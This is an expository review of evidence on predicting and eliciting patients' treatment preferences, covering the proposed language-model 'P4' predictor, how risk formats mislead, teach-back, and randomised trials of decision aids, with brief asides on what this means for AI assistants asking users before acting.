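Many ethicists disliked using a man's education and ancestry to decide whether he gets antibiotics. They argued that even an accurate prediction would not be based on his own reasons. In response, Brian Earp and others proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. It would be a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and perhaps questionnaire answers. Doctors could then ask it what the patient would want.

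Critics soon objected to this as well. People present themselves on social media as they would like others to see them. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a language model's answer. A model that finds little about medicine in someone's emails may fall back on whatever was common in its original training data. Families may also find it hard to dispute a prediction that seems to express their relative's own wishes.

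Marchegiani (2026) presents the fallback problem as a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages contain evidence about the decision, she argues, the family and doctors should read them directly, because training strips out who the patient was talking to, when, and whether it was a joke. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer based on what people in general say, and nobody will be able to distinguish it from one based on the patient's own views. She proposes that AI instead search the patient's records and show the relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources.

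The dilemma is most convincing when the evidence is a clear statement, such as an email in which the patient says he would never want to live on a ventilator. It is less convincing when the evidence is many faint hints spread over twenty years. A model might combine these better than an exhausted daughter would, but only a test could settle it. Her alternative looks useful for AI assistants, though she didn't design it for them. An assistant that says, "In March you told me you hate early trains, so I've booked the 9:00" gives the user something to check and correct.

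Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They accept that language models are sensitive to wording and that social media can mislead. They suggest using interviews and other sources, getting people's permission in advance, and leaving the final decision with humans. Their main argument is that critics hold the P4 to a standard that no surrogate meets. Some critics had asked for certainty that a prediction would match the patient's wishes, but relatives are wrong about a third of the time. This is a fair reply to anyone demanding certainty, but a weaker answer to Marchegiani, whose proposal would also improve on what relatives do now.

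### How accurate are language models?

There is very little direct evidence about how well language models predict an individual's treatment choices. When Earp and colleagues published their reply in April 2026, they were still working on a detailed prototype of the P4 and had not formally tested one. They rely on two other results.

The closer of the two is a 2025 prototype by Georg Starke and others, which used a different kind of machine learning to predict patients' preferences. Its developers describe its average accuracy of 70.6% as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Comparing it with the 68% from the earlier review is risky, because surrogates' accuracy rose from 68% to 78% when Shalowitz and colleagues picked a different set of scenarios. It is also hard to say how much the prototype had learned about individual patients without knowing how accurate a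 single guess for everyone would have been on the same questions.

The other result comes from outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a language model, which answered survey questions as each person. Earp and colleagues report its accuracy as about 85%, but this is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, a model that matched 68% of their answers would score 85%. The adjustment is reasonable, since a model can hardly be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves, but it means the 85% shouldn't be compared with the 68% for surrogates.

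Marchegiani adds that the model in this study was given the interview when it answered, whereas the P4 would be trained on a person's writings. She thinks the P4 would almost certainly do worse. That is a guess, but she is right that the study tested a different method. The predictions also required two hours of questions, so the study shows how well AI can guess only for people who have already answered many questions about themselves.

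### Does being asked matter if the guess is right?

All these accuracy figures compare a prediction with what somebody says they would choose. Earp and colleagues don't think that is quite the right target. Their example is a patient who always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. They think the P4 should recommend the drugs if doing so fits the patient's deeper values, even though the patient would have refused. This view has some merit, but if a predictor aims at deeper values, the person's disagreement is no longer enough to show that it is wrong. Aiming at deeper values also lets whoever runs the predictor decide which of a patient's wishes count, which is uncomfortably close to the paternalism that shared decision-making was meant to replace.

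Funer and Hempeler go further and argue that even a perfect prediction could not fully replace a patient's own choice. They rank a patient's explicit earlier instructions above any inference about what the patient would want. One reason is that the instructions are better evidence. The other, which they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is that a choice is an act as well as evidence of what the patient wants. A doctor who correctly guesses that a patient wants surgery still does not have the patient's decision to have it.

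Whether patients share this view is less clear. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 1,169 people imagined that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. Of these, 78.9% would want a predictor to help decide their treatment, and 15.2% would not. Supporters hoped it would get them the treatment they preferred or make things easier for their families. But respondents were comparing a prediction with a relative's judgement, because in the scenario nobody could ask them. The survey doesn't show how they would feel about a doctor who could have asked them but chose to rely on the predictor.

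Refolo and colleagues also note that people have preferences about both their treatment and how others make decisions for them. A patient might want her husband to decide even if he is likely to misjudge which treatment she would want. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether patients care more about who makes the decision or what the decision is, and left the question to future research.

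How much it matters that an AI assistant asks the user first probably depends a lot on the task, though this is an inference from arguments about medicine. Few people would feel wronged if an assistant correctly guessed that they wanted an aisle seat and booked it, and asking about such choices becomes less useful as the assistant's guesses improve. More people would feel wronged if it correctly guessed that they wanted to turn down a job and sent the email without asking.

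## Do people understand the options well enough to answer?

A patient's answer to "Would you like this operation?" depends on what she believes about the operation as well as on her values. She knows what she wants, which is why asking her seems better than guessing, but she may be wrong about the operation. If she thinks it works for ninety people in a hundred when it works for ten, she might agree to an operation she would otherwise refuse. The studies that scored relatives' guesses treated the patient's own answer as correct, so it matters how well informed such answers usually are.

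### What patients believe when nobody gives them special help

Patients tend to be too optimistic about treatments and tests. Hoffmann and Del Mar (2015), in *Patients' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests*, reviewed 35 studies in which 27,323 patients estimated what a treatment or test would do. Most participants overestimated 22 of the 34 benefits for which the studies gave usable figures, and most underestimated 10 of the 15 harms. At least half the participants were right about only two benefits and two harms.

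These are counts of benefits and harms, not of patients, and they don't show how large people's errors were. There is also less evidence on harms, because 22 of the 35 studies covered only benefits. But overestimating benefits and underestimating harms both make treatment look better than it is.

Doctors can't always correct these beliefs, because they make similar mistakes. According to *Clinicians' expectations of the benefits and harms of treatments, screening, and tests* (2017), clinicians rarely had accurate expectations, and they overestimated benefits and underestimated harms more often than the reverse.

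Surgical patients often understand too little even after a consent discussion. *Informed consent* (2009) reports that patients had an adequate overall understanding in 6 of 21 studies and an adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14.

Researchers know more about consent to clinical trials. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, which pools many studies, estimates that 69.6% of participants understood the purpose of the trial, 67.0% understood its risks and side effects, and 64.1% knew they could have another treatment if they withdrew. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk.

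Understanding varies widely around the averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of trial participants. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7% understood the side effects, while in a study of 1,835 people in Botswana, between 87% and 94% answered correctly about risk. Part of this gap may come from the tests, since the Botswana researchers used true-or-false questions, which a guesser gets right half the time. In an Italian study, participants could consult the consent form while they answered, but their scores on the trial's benefits still ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found the right passage.

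Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that ordinary patients understand even less than trial participants, because trial staff probably explain more. A survey of routine cancer treatment, *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?*, gives this guess some support. In the survey, 18% of patients were partly unclear about the goal of their treatment, and another 7% didn't know it. Although 43% said nobody had discussed alternatives, 75% agreed the doctor had presented the chances and risks well.

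Patients often overestimate how well they understand. Among 105 Argentine rheumatology patients in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test of it. In *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials*, most patients reported good comprehension, yet 20% couldn't name their cancer diagnosis correctly. An AI assistant that ends an explanation with "Does that make sense?" therefore probably learns little from a yes.

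### What "halves the risk" means

Some of the confusion comes from how people present the numbers. Suppose that 2 in 100 people like the patient will have a stroke in the next ten years, and that a daily pill reduces this to 1 in 100. A doctor could describe the benefit in several ways, all of them true.

| Format | What the doctor says | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | "The pill halves your risk" | (2 − 1) / 2 = 50% |
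| Absolute risk reduction | "The pill lowers your risk by one percentage point" | 2% − 1% = 1 point |
| Two rates with the same denominator | "Without the pill, 2 in 100 people have a stroke. With it, 1 in 100 do" | None needed |
| 1-in-X | "Your risk falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100" | 100 / 2 = 50 |
| Number needed to treat | "For one person to avoid a stroke, 100 people have to take the pill" | 1 / 0.01 = 100 |

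Bodemer (2014) defines the absolute risk reduction as the risk without treatment minus the risk with it. Dividing that difference by the risk without treatment gives the relative risk reduction, which doesn't show how large the original risk was. A pill that reduced strokes from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100 would halve the risk, as the pill in the table does, but it would spare 20 people in every 100 a stroke instead of one. Of the other 99 people who take the pill in the table, 98 would not have had a stroke anyway and one has a stroke despite taking it.

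Giving benefits in one format and harms in another is worse. Suppose the pill also raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A leaflet could include the true statement that the pill "halves your risk of stroke and raises your risk of bleeding by just one percentage point". This makes the benefit sound much larger than the harm, but for every 100 people who take the pill, it prevents one stroke and causes one extra serious bleed.

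Experiments show that the format of health figures affects what people want to do. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, examined 101 studies for Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviews research on presenting such figures to the public. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more inclined to act, for example by choosing a treatment, when they saw the relative reduction than when they saw the two rates or the absolute difference. The other three showed no significant difference. The reviewers graded the consistency and quality of findings instead of averaging their effects, so the direction of the effect is well established but its size isn't. Many of the studies also measured intentions, which may differ from what people would do.

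*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports one high-quality experiment in which people were better at picking the most effective of several treatments from relative reductions than from absolute ones. This makes sense because, when every drug starts from the same risk, the best drug has the largest relative reduction. But a patient can't tell from that figure whether even the best drug is worth taking. Two other findings showed that people worked out the actual difference in risk more accurately from a pair of percentages than from a relative reduction.

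### Formats that make the numbers easier to use

Readers comparing a risk of 1 in 50 with a risk of 1 in 100 have to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, recommend giving every risk with the same denominator, preferably a small one such as 100. They advise against the 1-in-X format because it makes risks seem larger, an effect they describe as small but consistent. Benda and colleagues report that people did better with rates such as 5 in 100 than with percentages or 1-in-X in four of the five findings that tested calculations. However, one large study found that people answered questions about a table of drug facts more accurately when it used percentages. The best format depends partly on what the reader has to do with the numbers.

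Words convey risk less reliably than numbers. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that readers overestimated the risk of side effects when leaflets described it in words.

People can also misread a number if it isn't clear whom it describes. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a woman who hears that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem". She might think she will have problems in 30% of her own sexual encounters, when the figure refers to the share of patients who have problems. Beginning the sentence with "Of every 100 people who take this drug" would prevent the mistake.

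Pictures help people compare risks if they also show the people who are unaffected. An icon array is a grid of small figures, usually 100 or 1,000, with the affected ones coloured in. For the stroke pill, one grid would have two coloured figures and 98 plain ones, and the other would have one coloured figure and 99 plain ones. If the designer leaves out the plain figures, the reader sees only two figures next to one, and the benefit looks bigger. All five findings that Benda and colleagues cite on this point agree. There isn't enough evidence that animating the grid or letting the user explore it helps, according to *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, though an AI assistant could easily do either.

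Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but wrongly gives a positive result to 10% of healthy people. Most readers would struggle to work out from these percentages what a positive result means. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people within a single group, make this easier. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 99 also test positive. That makes 107 positive results, of which 8 are correct, so someone who tests positive has about a 7.5% chance of having the disease.

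McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, report that people solve Bayesian inference problems, such as working out what a positive test means, better with natural frequencies than with separate percentages. But in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, most medical and psychology students still got the meaning of a positive test wrong when given natural frequencies. Only 36.2% got it right, compared with 21.6% when they were given odds and a figure for how much a positive result changes those odds. Among the psychology students alone, the advantage of natural frequencies was not statistically significant.

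Much of this advice now has good support. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared 1,119 findings from 316 papers with 35 recommendations written in 2021 for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a set of quality criteria for decision aids. It found strong evidence for using consistent denominators and pictures that include the unaffected people, and against using verbal terms, 1-in-X formats and relative risks. The evidence was weaker for labels such as "high risk". No finding contradicted the recommendations.

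*Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of voting by 202 participants from 26 countries. The new version has seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that it needs to meet to avoid biasing decisions, and 54 that might improve it. The vote shows what informed people agree on, but the experiments are better evidence of what patients understand.

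### Low numeracy and teach-back

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use mathematical ideas. Bonner and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% of adults in 23 wealthy countries are at or below the lowest level, at which people can count, sort and do basic arithmetic but little more. Less numerate people are more likely to overestimate risks, and wording, mood and vivid stories influence them more. Numeracy seems to improve decisions mainly among people who believe they are good with numbers. Small studies suggest that a substantial proportion of doctors also have trouble with the numbers used in medicine.

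*The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication* notes that people often want numbers, which can improve comprehension and trust if people can use them, so leaving them out isn't an obvious solution. Bonner and colleagues advise doing the arithmetic for the reader. A leaflet should give the difference between two risks so that a worried patient doesn't have to subtract. Decision aids built along these lines increase knowledge, including among older people (van Weert, van Munster and colleagues, 2016, *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*).

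Even a clear explanation can leave a patient with a mistaken idea that nobody notices. In teach-back, the clinician explains the options, asks the patient to restate them in her own words, and explains again whatever she missed or got wrong. The clinician might say, "I want to make sure I explained that properly. What will you tell your husband about the pill?" The woman who misunderstood the antidepressant figure could read many leaflets without revealing her mistake, but she would probably reveal it if she had to explain what the 30% meant.

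Between 2008 and 2018, three trials compared ordinary consent with a discussion that included teach-back or a similar test with feedback. In all three, patients who had the discussion understood more. Extra or simplified written material clearly improved understanding in only 6 of 14 comparisons. The teach-back results are encouraging, but they deserve some caution because there were only three trials and many trials of ways to improve consent had serious weaknesses.

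An AI assistant could use teach-back, asking users to explain the options in their own words, before helping them choose a pension, but people wouldn't tolerate this when booking a train. In most tasks, the assistant would do better to state the consequence of an answer, such as "If I book this one and you cancel, you lose the £50", and let the user object, though the user may not read the warning.

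### What a mistaken answer reveals

Suppose a woman would take a daily pill to prevent stroke only if it prevented at least 5 strokes for every 100 people who took it. Her threshold reflects her values, including how much she dreads a stroke and how much she dislikes taking pills. Her doctor tells her that the pill halves the risk. She imagines strokes falling from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, which would be 10 strokes prevented, so she says yes. The pill actually reduces strokes from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100, so by her own threshold she would have said no if she had known the numbers.

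Her yes is unreliable evidence of what she wants. The doctor can infer from it only that her threshold is lower than the benefit she imagined, without knowing what benefit that was. Asking "Are you sure?" would probably get another yes, because she would still be imagining the same benefit. The doctor would uncover her mistake by asking, "How much do you think the pill would help?"

Hoffmann and Del Mar's results suggest that patients' mistakes lean towards treatment. A clinic that carefully asked every patient but explained nothing could therefore treat too many of them while believing that it was following their wishes. If the mistakes were random, individuals would still get the wrong treatment, but the mistakes would roughly cancel out over many patients.

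This also complicates studies of how well relatives and statistical models guess what patients would choose. A husband who predicted that this woman would refuse the pill would count as wrong, even though he had understood her values. Nobody knows how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat a patient's uninformed answer as a perfect standard.

### Can people state their values without the numbers?

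People may not need to master probabilities to know what matters to them. Katherine, the hypothetical patient with breast cancer, can say without calculating anything that she dreads the journeys to radiotherapy. Bonner and colleagues suggest that understanding the general meaning of a risk, such as whether it is high or low, may sometimes be enough, though they say this needs evidence.

*Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* tested five ways of presenting the effects of further treatment after breast cancer surgery. Women who saw no probabilities rated the risk of hormone treatment higher than women who saw them as pictures (7.3 against 6.4), but the format had no significant effect on women's hypothetical decisions. The study divided fewer than 300 women among the five formats, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

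Lewis, Golin and colleagues (2010), in *A targeted decision aid for the elderly*, gave 46 people aged 75 and over a decision aid about screening for bowel cancer. Beforehand, only 4% could answer at least 10 of 15 questions about screening correctly, yet 67% said they wanted it. Afterwards, 52% reached that score, and seven people had changed their minds, five of them against screening. The other 39 kept the preference they had stated while knowing very little. This is modest support for the objection, because nearly half still lacked adequate knowledge at the end, and the study had no control group to show how many would have changed their minds without the aid.

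In another exercise in the decision aid, participants expressed their values without doing any calculation, by choosing one card from each of nine pairs. In one pair, one card said that the person would want to know about a cancer even if it would never cause problems, and the other said the opposite. A researcher counted the choices, told the participant which way she seemed to lean and asked whether she agreed. But some cards described a risk as "small" or a benefit as "uncertain", and people can imagine very different risks when they read "small".

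People can usually describe what they like, fear and find tiresome without percentages, so the objection is right about those. It is much less convincing about trade-offs. A patient may sincerely say "I'd do anything to avoid a stroke" but no longer mean it once she learns that the pill would help 1 person in 100. The 14 findings in which relative figures made people more inclined to act are hard to explain if people's choices don't depend on the numbers they hear.

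A doctor can get around the problem by asking the patient about her values and combining them with the probabilities. This depends on the doctor knowing the probabilities, and clinicians' expectations are often wrong. The patient also can't check the result.

An AI assistant could divide the work similarly, though this is an inference from the medical evidence. Suppose a train ticket costs £50, and the user can pay £20 more for cover that refunds the fare if they cancel. If the assistant only asks "Do you want cancellation cover?", the user has to do the arithmetic. The assistant could instead say that the cover saves money on average only if the chance of cancelling is above 40 in 100, and ask how likely the user's plans are to change. A user who puts the chance at 10 in 100 may still want the cover because they hate losing money, and the assistant can then be fairly confident that this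 is a preference and not a misunderstanding.

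## What changes when people are informed and consulted?

The woman who accepted the stroke pill by mistake needed someone to explain the pill more clearly and ask how much benefit she wanted. Decision aids are meant to do both.

Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The trials determined at random who received a decision aid and who received usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of a clinical guideline, a leaflet about something else or nothing. They covered 71 decisions, most often about heart and circulatory treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatment.

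Most patients who got usual care presumably still saw a doctor, and some of those doctors will have asked them what they wanted. The trials therefore compare a careful way of informing and asking people with usual care, whereas an AI assistant chooses between asking and silently deciding.

### Results of the 209 trials

The table gives the main results. Certainty is the reviewers' confidence in each estimate, on a scale of very low, low, moderate and high.

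| Outcome | Difference from usual care (95% confidence interval) | Trials (participants) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice fits the person's informed values | 1.75 times as many people (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 (7,796) | High |
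| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 (7.7 to 12.3 lower) | 58 (12,104) | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 (6.0 to 9.7 lower) | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference: 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 (3,707) | High |

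The knowledge result is the best supported, since it comes from more than a hundred trials that tested people on facts. On a ten-question quiz, 11.9 points is slightly more than one extra correct answer, so the reviewers are a little generous in calling the increase large. People's understanding of the risks may have improved more. If 30 in 100 people understood the risks accurately with usual care, a ratio of 1.94 means about 58 would with an aid.

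The results for feeling uninformed and feeling unclear come from the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire with statements such as "It is clear which benefits and harms matter most to me". People know whether they received an aid, and that knowledge could affect their reported feelings more easily than their quiz scores. Patients also often overestimate how well they understand. Being less torn is a benefit in itself, but these results are weaker evidence that people decided well.

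The ratio of 0.72 means that if 25 in 100 patients would leave the decision to the clinician without an aid, about 18 would do so after using one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the other seven wanted to decide.

The estimates have shrunk a little as trials have accumulated. In the previous edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) put the gain in knowledge at 13.3 points and the ratio for choices that fit people's values at 2.06. The direction of the effects has stayed the same, and the certainty of the evidence for the second result has risen from low to moderate.

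The gain in knowledge may also fade. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) pooled trials of decision aids for operations that patients can schedule in advance. Knowledge rose by about a third of a standard deviation at first, but in the four trials that tested people again, typically after four or five months, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Losing that knowledge hardly matters to someone who has already had the operation. Cheng and colleagues also found that aids people used by themselves improved knowledge, while aids that clinicians delivered did not. This is mildly encouraging for software that explains options, although the trials didn't test AI assistants.

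### What counts as a choice that fits someone's values?

Of all the results, the ratio of 1.75 bears most directly on whether people get what they want, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary for the public, explains that confidence in it is only moderate because few of the trials (about one in ten) measured this outcome.

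The ratio doesn't show how many people would have chosen well anyway, just as telling a patient that a pill "halves your risk" doesn't show how high the risk was. *Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2015) gives percentages from 11 earlier trials. On average, 38.2% of people made a choice that fitted their values without an aid and 49.5% did with one, or about one extra person in nine. In individual trials, the share without an aid ranged from 12.2% to 67%. A ratio of 1.75 can't apply across that whole range, since 1.75 times 67% is 117%.

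Researchers also disagree about what "fits their values" means. The obvious way to measure the fit is to ask people what matters to them, record what they choose and see how well the two match. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, examined 86 trials and found 13 that had measured the fit, using very different methods. Two checked whether patients received the treatment they said they preferred. Another compared how much screened and unscreened men worried about dying of prostate cancer. Two others used statistical models to see how well people's goals predicted their choices.

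Six of the 13 used the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which combines several scores. In some versions, a person has made an informed choice if she meets three conditions:

- she scores above a set mark on a knowledge test
- she has a low score for feeling unclear about her values
- she can name the option she wants.

Nobody checks whether the option a person chooses matches their values. Suppose a man passes a quiz about bowel cancer screening, says he is clear about what matters to him and says he wants the test. He counts as a success even if what matters most to him is avoiding medical tests. Decision aids raise knowledge and make people feel clearer about their values, so they were almost certain to improve this combined score. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent improvement in choices may be only those two results counted again.

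Munro and colleagues' figures add to this suspicion. In the eight trials that used the combined measure, people with an aid were 48% more likely to make a choice that counted as fitting their values, but the confidence interval (1% to 116%) only just excluded no effect. The three trials with other measures that they could pool showed no significant difference, though three trials could easily miss a modest one. The later journal version, *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2016), concludes that the existing measures need improvement.

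It is safer to treat the 2024 ratio as good evidence that more people end up informed and decided, and as weaker evidence that they end up with the option that suits them. The ratio does include newer trials, some of which may have measured that fit better.

Even a direct comparison of values and choices depends on people being able to state their values usefully. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, who rated how important various things would be to them in serious illness. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. A doctor who has to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one learns almost nothing from a patient who rates both 10. Some ratings also had very little connection with the treatments people said they would want.

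An AI assistant would probably run into the same problem if it asked someone booking a train to rate how important price, speed and comfort are. It would learn more by asking how much extra they would pay to leave after nine, although this is an inference from a survey about medical care.

### How much comes from being asked?

A decision aid both informs people and asks about their values, so its overall effect doesn't show how much the asking contributes. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, come closer to showing this. They reviewed 33 articles about trials of explicit values exercises, in which people do something to clarify what matters to them, such as fill in a worksheet, rank the features of a treatment or divide points among them. They excluded studies that couldn't separate the exercise from the rest of the decision aid.

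The explicit exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by 4 percentage points (2 to 6), compared with no exercise or with merely encouraging people to think about their values. Roughly 25 people would have to do an exercise for one of them to avoid such a choice. That is clearly worthwhile for cancer surgery, because the exercise takes little effort and the mistake may be permanent. When an assistant is choosing between two similar trains, a gain that small might not justify interrupting the user.

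Multicriteria decision analysis did better than the other kinds of exercise. In it, a person says how much each feature matters, and a model calculates how well each option fits. Witteman and colleagues suggest that designers consider it. But if researchers also judge the final choice by calculating how well it fits the person's ratings, this method has an advantage, because people have already seen the result of a similar calculation.

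The average of 4 points could also hide large differences between people. Someone who already knows that she dreads radiotherapy gains nothing from a worksheet about it, but someone who has never considered the journeys it involves might gain a lot.

### A trial of breast surgery in Mumbai

In *Effectiveness of a Decision Aid Plus Standard Care in Surgical Management*, Joshi, Ramarajan and colleagues (2023) analysed 245 women with early breast cancer at a large hospital in Mumbai. Like Katherine, the women faced a choice between a lumpectomy with radiotherapy and a mastectomy. A surgeon first explained both operations to each woman without favouring either.

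The control group then filled in a questionnaire about the decision. The other women first used an online aid that asked them to weigh the appearance of the breast against the side effects and cost of radiotherapy. Each question depended on their earlier answers. One group used the aid alone. Another used it with a close relative, because male relatives often influence such decisions in India. Almost 90% of these relatives were men.

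| | Surgeon's advice only | Aid used alone | Aid used with a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matched the operation | 57.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| Unsure what they wanted | 22.8% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| Had breast-conserving surgery | 84.8% | 88.8% | 87.7% |

Most of the gap in the first row between the control group and the women who used the aid alone comes from how Joshi and colleagues counted women who were unsure, rather than from more women getting the operation they wanted. They counted every unsure woman as a mismatch, whatever operation she had, and the control group had about twice as many unsure women as the other groups. Among women who stated a preference, 72% to 76% of the control group had the operation they wanted, compared with 76% to 79% of those who used the aid alone and 79% to 87% of those who used it with a relative. (The exact figures depend on how many of the unsure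 women had their surgery elsewhere.)

The original gap between those two groups is also less certain than it looks. Joshi and colleagues report a significantly higher match in both groups that used the aid. But by their counts, 57 of 80 women who used it alone had a match, compared with 44 of 76 in the control group. An ordinary two-sided test gives about an 8% chance of a difference at least that large if the aid had no effect. The result for women who used the aid with a relative is firmer.

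Surgeons performed breast-conserving surgery at almost the same rate in all three groups. They didn't know how the women had answered the questionnaire. In the group that used the aid alone, 14 women said they wanted a mastectomy, but only 9 women had one at the hospital. Some may have changed their minds, and three women in the group had no surgery there. Still, the aid seems to have made women surer of what they wanted without much effect on what surgeons did.

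The women who used the aid were surer of their decision. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more conflict about the decision, they averaged 1.34 when they used it alone and 1.31 when they used it with a relative, compared with 1.66 in the control group. Being surer is a benefit to someone with cancer, but it is a separate benefit from getting a better operation, and the match percentages combine the two.

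### Do people choose differently?

Early reviews suggested that informed patients choose surgery less often. In the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, people who used decision aids were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery. By 2017, the estimated reduction had fallen to 14%, and it was statistically significant only if the reviewers left out a trial about preventive mastectomy for women with a high genetic risk of breast cancer.

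Cheng and colleagues looked at a wider range of operations and found almost no overall difference. Across 42 trials, 46.7% of people who used an aid chose the more invasive option, compared with 47.9% of those who didn't. The researchers rated the certainty of this result as very low, partly because results varied between trials.

Some of that disagreement may come from the type of operation. In two trials about back surgery, people who used an aid were 30% less likely to choose surgery, though the confidence interval just included no effect. In five trials about hysterectomy or the preventive removal of breasts or ovaries, they were 12% more likely to choose the operation. For knee replacement, *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making* describes two studies in which operations fell by 14% to 38%, and another in which they didn't fall significantly. When Cheng and colleagues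 pooled six trials of joint replacement, they found no difference. Their test for differences between types of operation was inconclusive (P = 0.08), so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the result for any one type.

Sepucha and colleagues note that the effect on costs seems to depend on how often people already had the treatment, and the effect on choices probably does too. Informing patients should reduce operations if many people are having surgery they wouldn't want once they understood it, and should increase the use of a useful treatment that doctors offer too rarely. In the 2017 edition, people with diabetes who used an aid were 65% more likely to start a new medicine, although only four small trials measured this.

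The total number of operations can also stay the same when many individual decisions change. If ten patients decide against an operation after using a decision aid and ten others decide to have one, the total is unchanged, but twenty people have changed their treatment.

People who change their choice after using a decision aid do not necessarily make a better one. The 2017 reviewers found that people who used aids were 12% less likely to choose a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Some men had probably learned about harms they wanted to avoid. But evidence about the test has since changed. Pulse, a news site for health professionals, quotes a newer review's author as saying "with moderate certainty" that PSA screening reduces deaths from prostate cancer in men with a sufficient life expectancy. His co-author adds that this is not a blanket endorsement of screening everyone. An aid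 from before this finding could have led some men to decline a test they would choose today. Sepucha and colleagues list out-of-date aids among the possible sources of harm, and an AI assistant that explains options from old information could mislead people in the same way.

### Health, adherence and cost

The trials provide much less evidence about what happened to people after they decided. In *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?*, a one-page summary of the 2024 review, Jordan (2024) states that no study measured preference-linked health outcomes, which show whether people got the results they had said they cared about. For example, if a woman chose a new knee because she wanted to walk to the shops without pain, a researcher could ask her a year later whether she can. Jordan also calls the evidence inadequate on whether people stick with the option they chose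 and on effects on health systems.

Studies mostly find no difference in ordinary health measures. Cheng and colleagues found no effect on quality of life, anxiety or depression among people considering surgery, but only a handful of trials measured each. The reviewers in 2017 also reported no apparent differences in anxiety or general health. Of the six studies of cost they found, two reported lower costs with an aid and four reported similar costs. Sepucha and colleagues mention a large American project in which widespread use of aids for hip and knee arthritis led to fewer operations and lower costs, but they don't think cost should be the main test of an aid.

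They also argue that health outcomes are a poor test. Decision aids are for choices between reasonable options, so there is often no clearly healthier one to steer people towards. A patient can reasonably choose surgery and still suffer a rare complication. And a scale that always rates a longer life as better would give a lower score to someone who knowingly gave up a few months to avoid chemotherapy.

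These are good reasons not to judge an aid by how long its users live. They don't justify the lack of preference-linked measures, which avoid most of these problems by comparing each person's result with that person's own aims. Luck would still affect individual results, but in a randomised trial it should affect both groups about equally. Until researchers measure such outcomes, the claim that informed choices leave people better off in the ways they care about will be supported mainly by its plausibility.

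The 2024 review reports with confidence that decision aids make no difference to regret. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that involving patients will leave them blaming themselves, but it is less informative about whether they chose well. Like Susan before she talked to her friend, a patient who hasn't heard of the alternative may be content with a poor choice, while a well-informed patient may regret a good one because she knows what she gave up.

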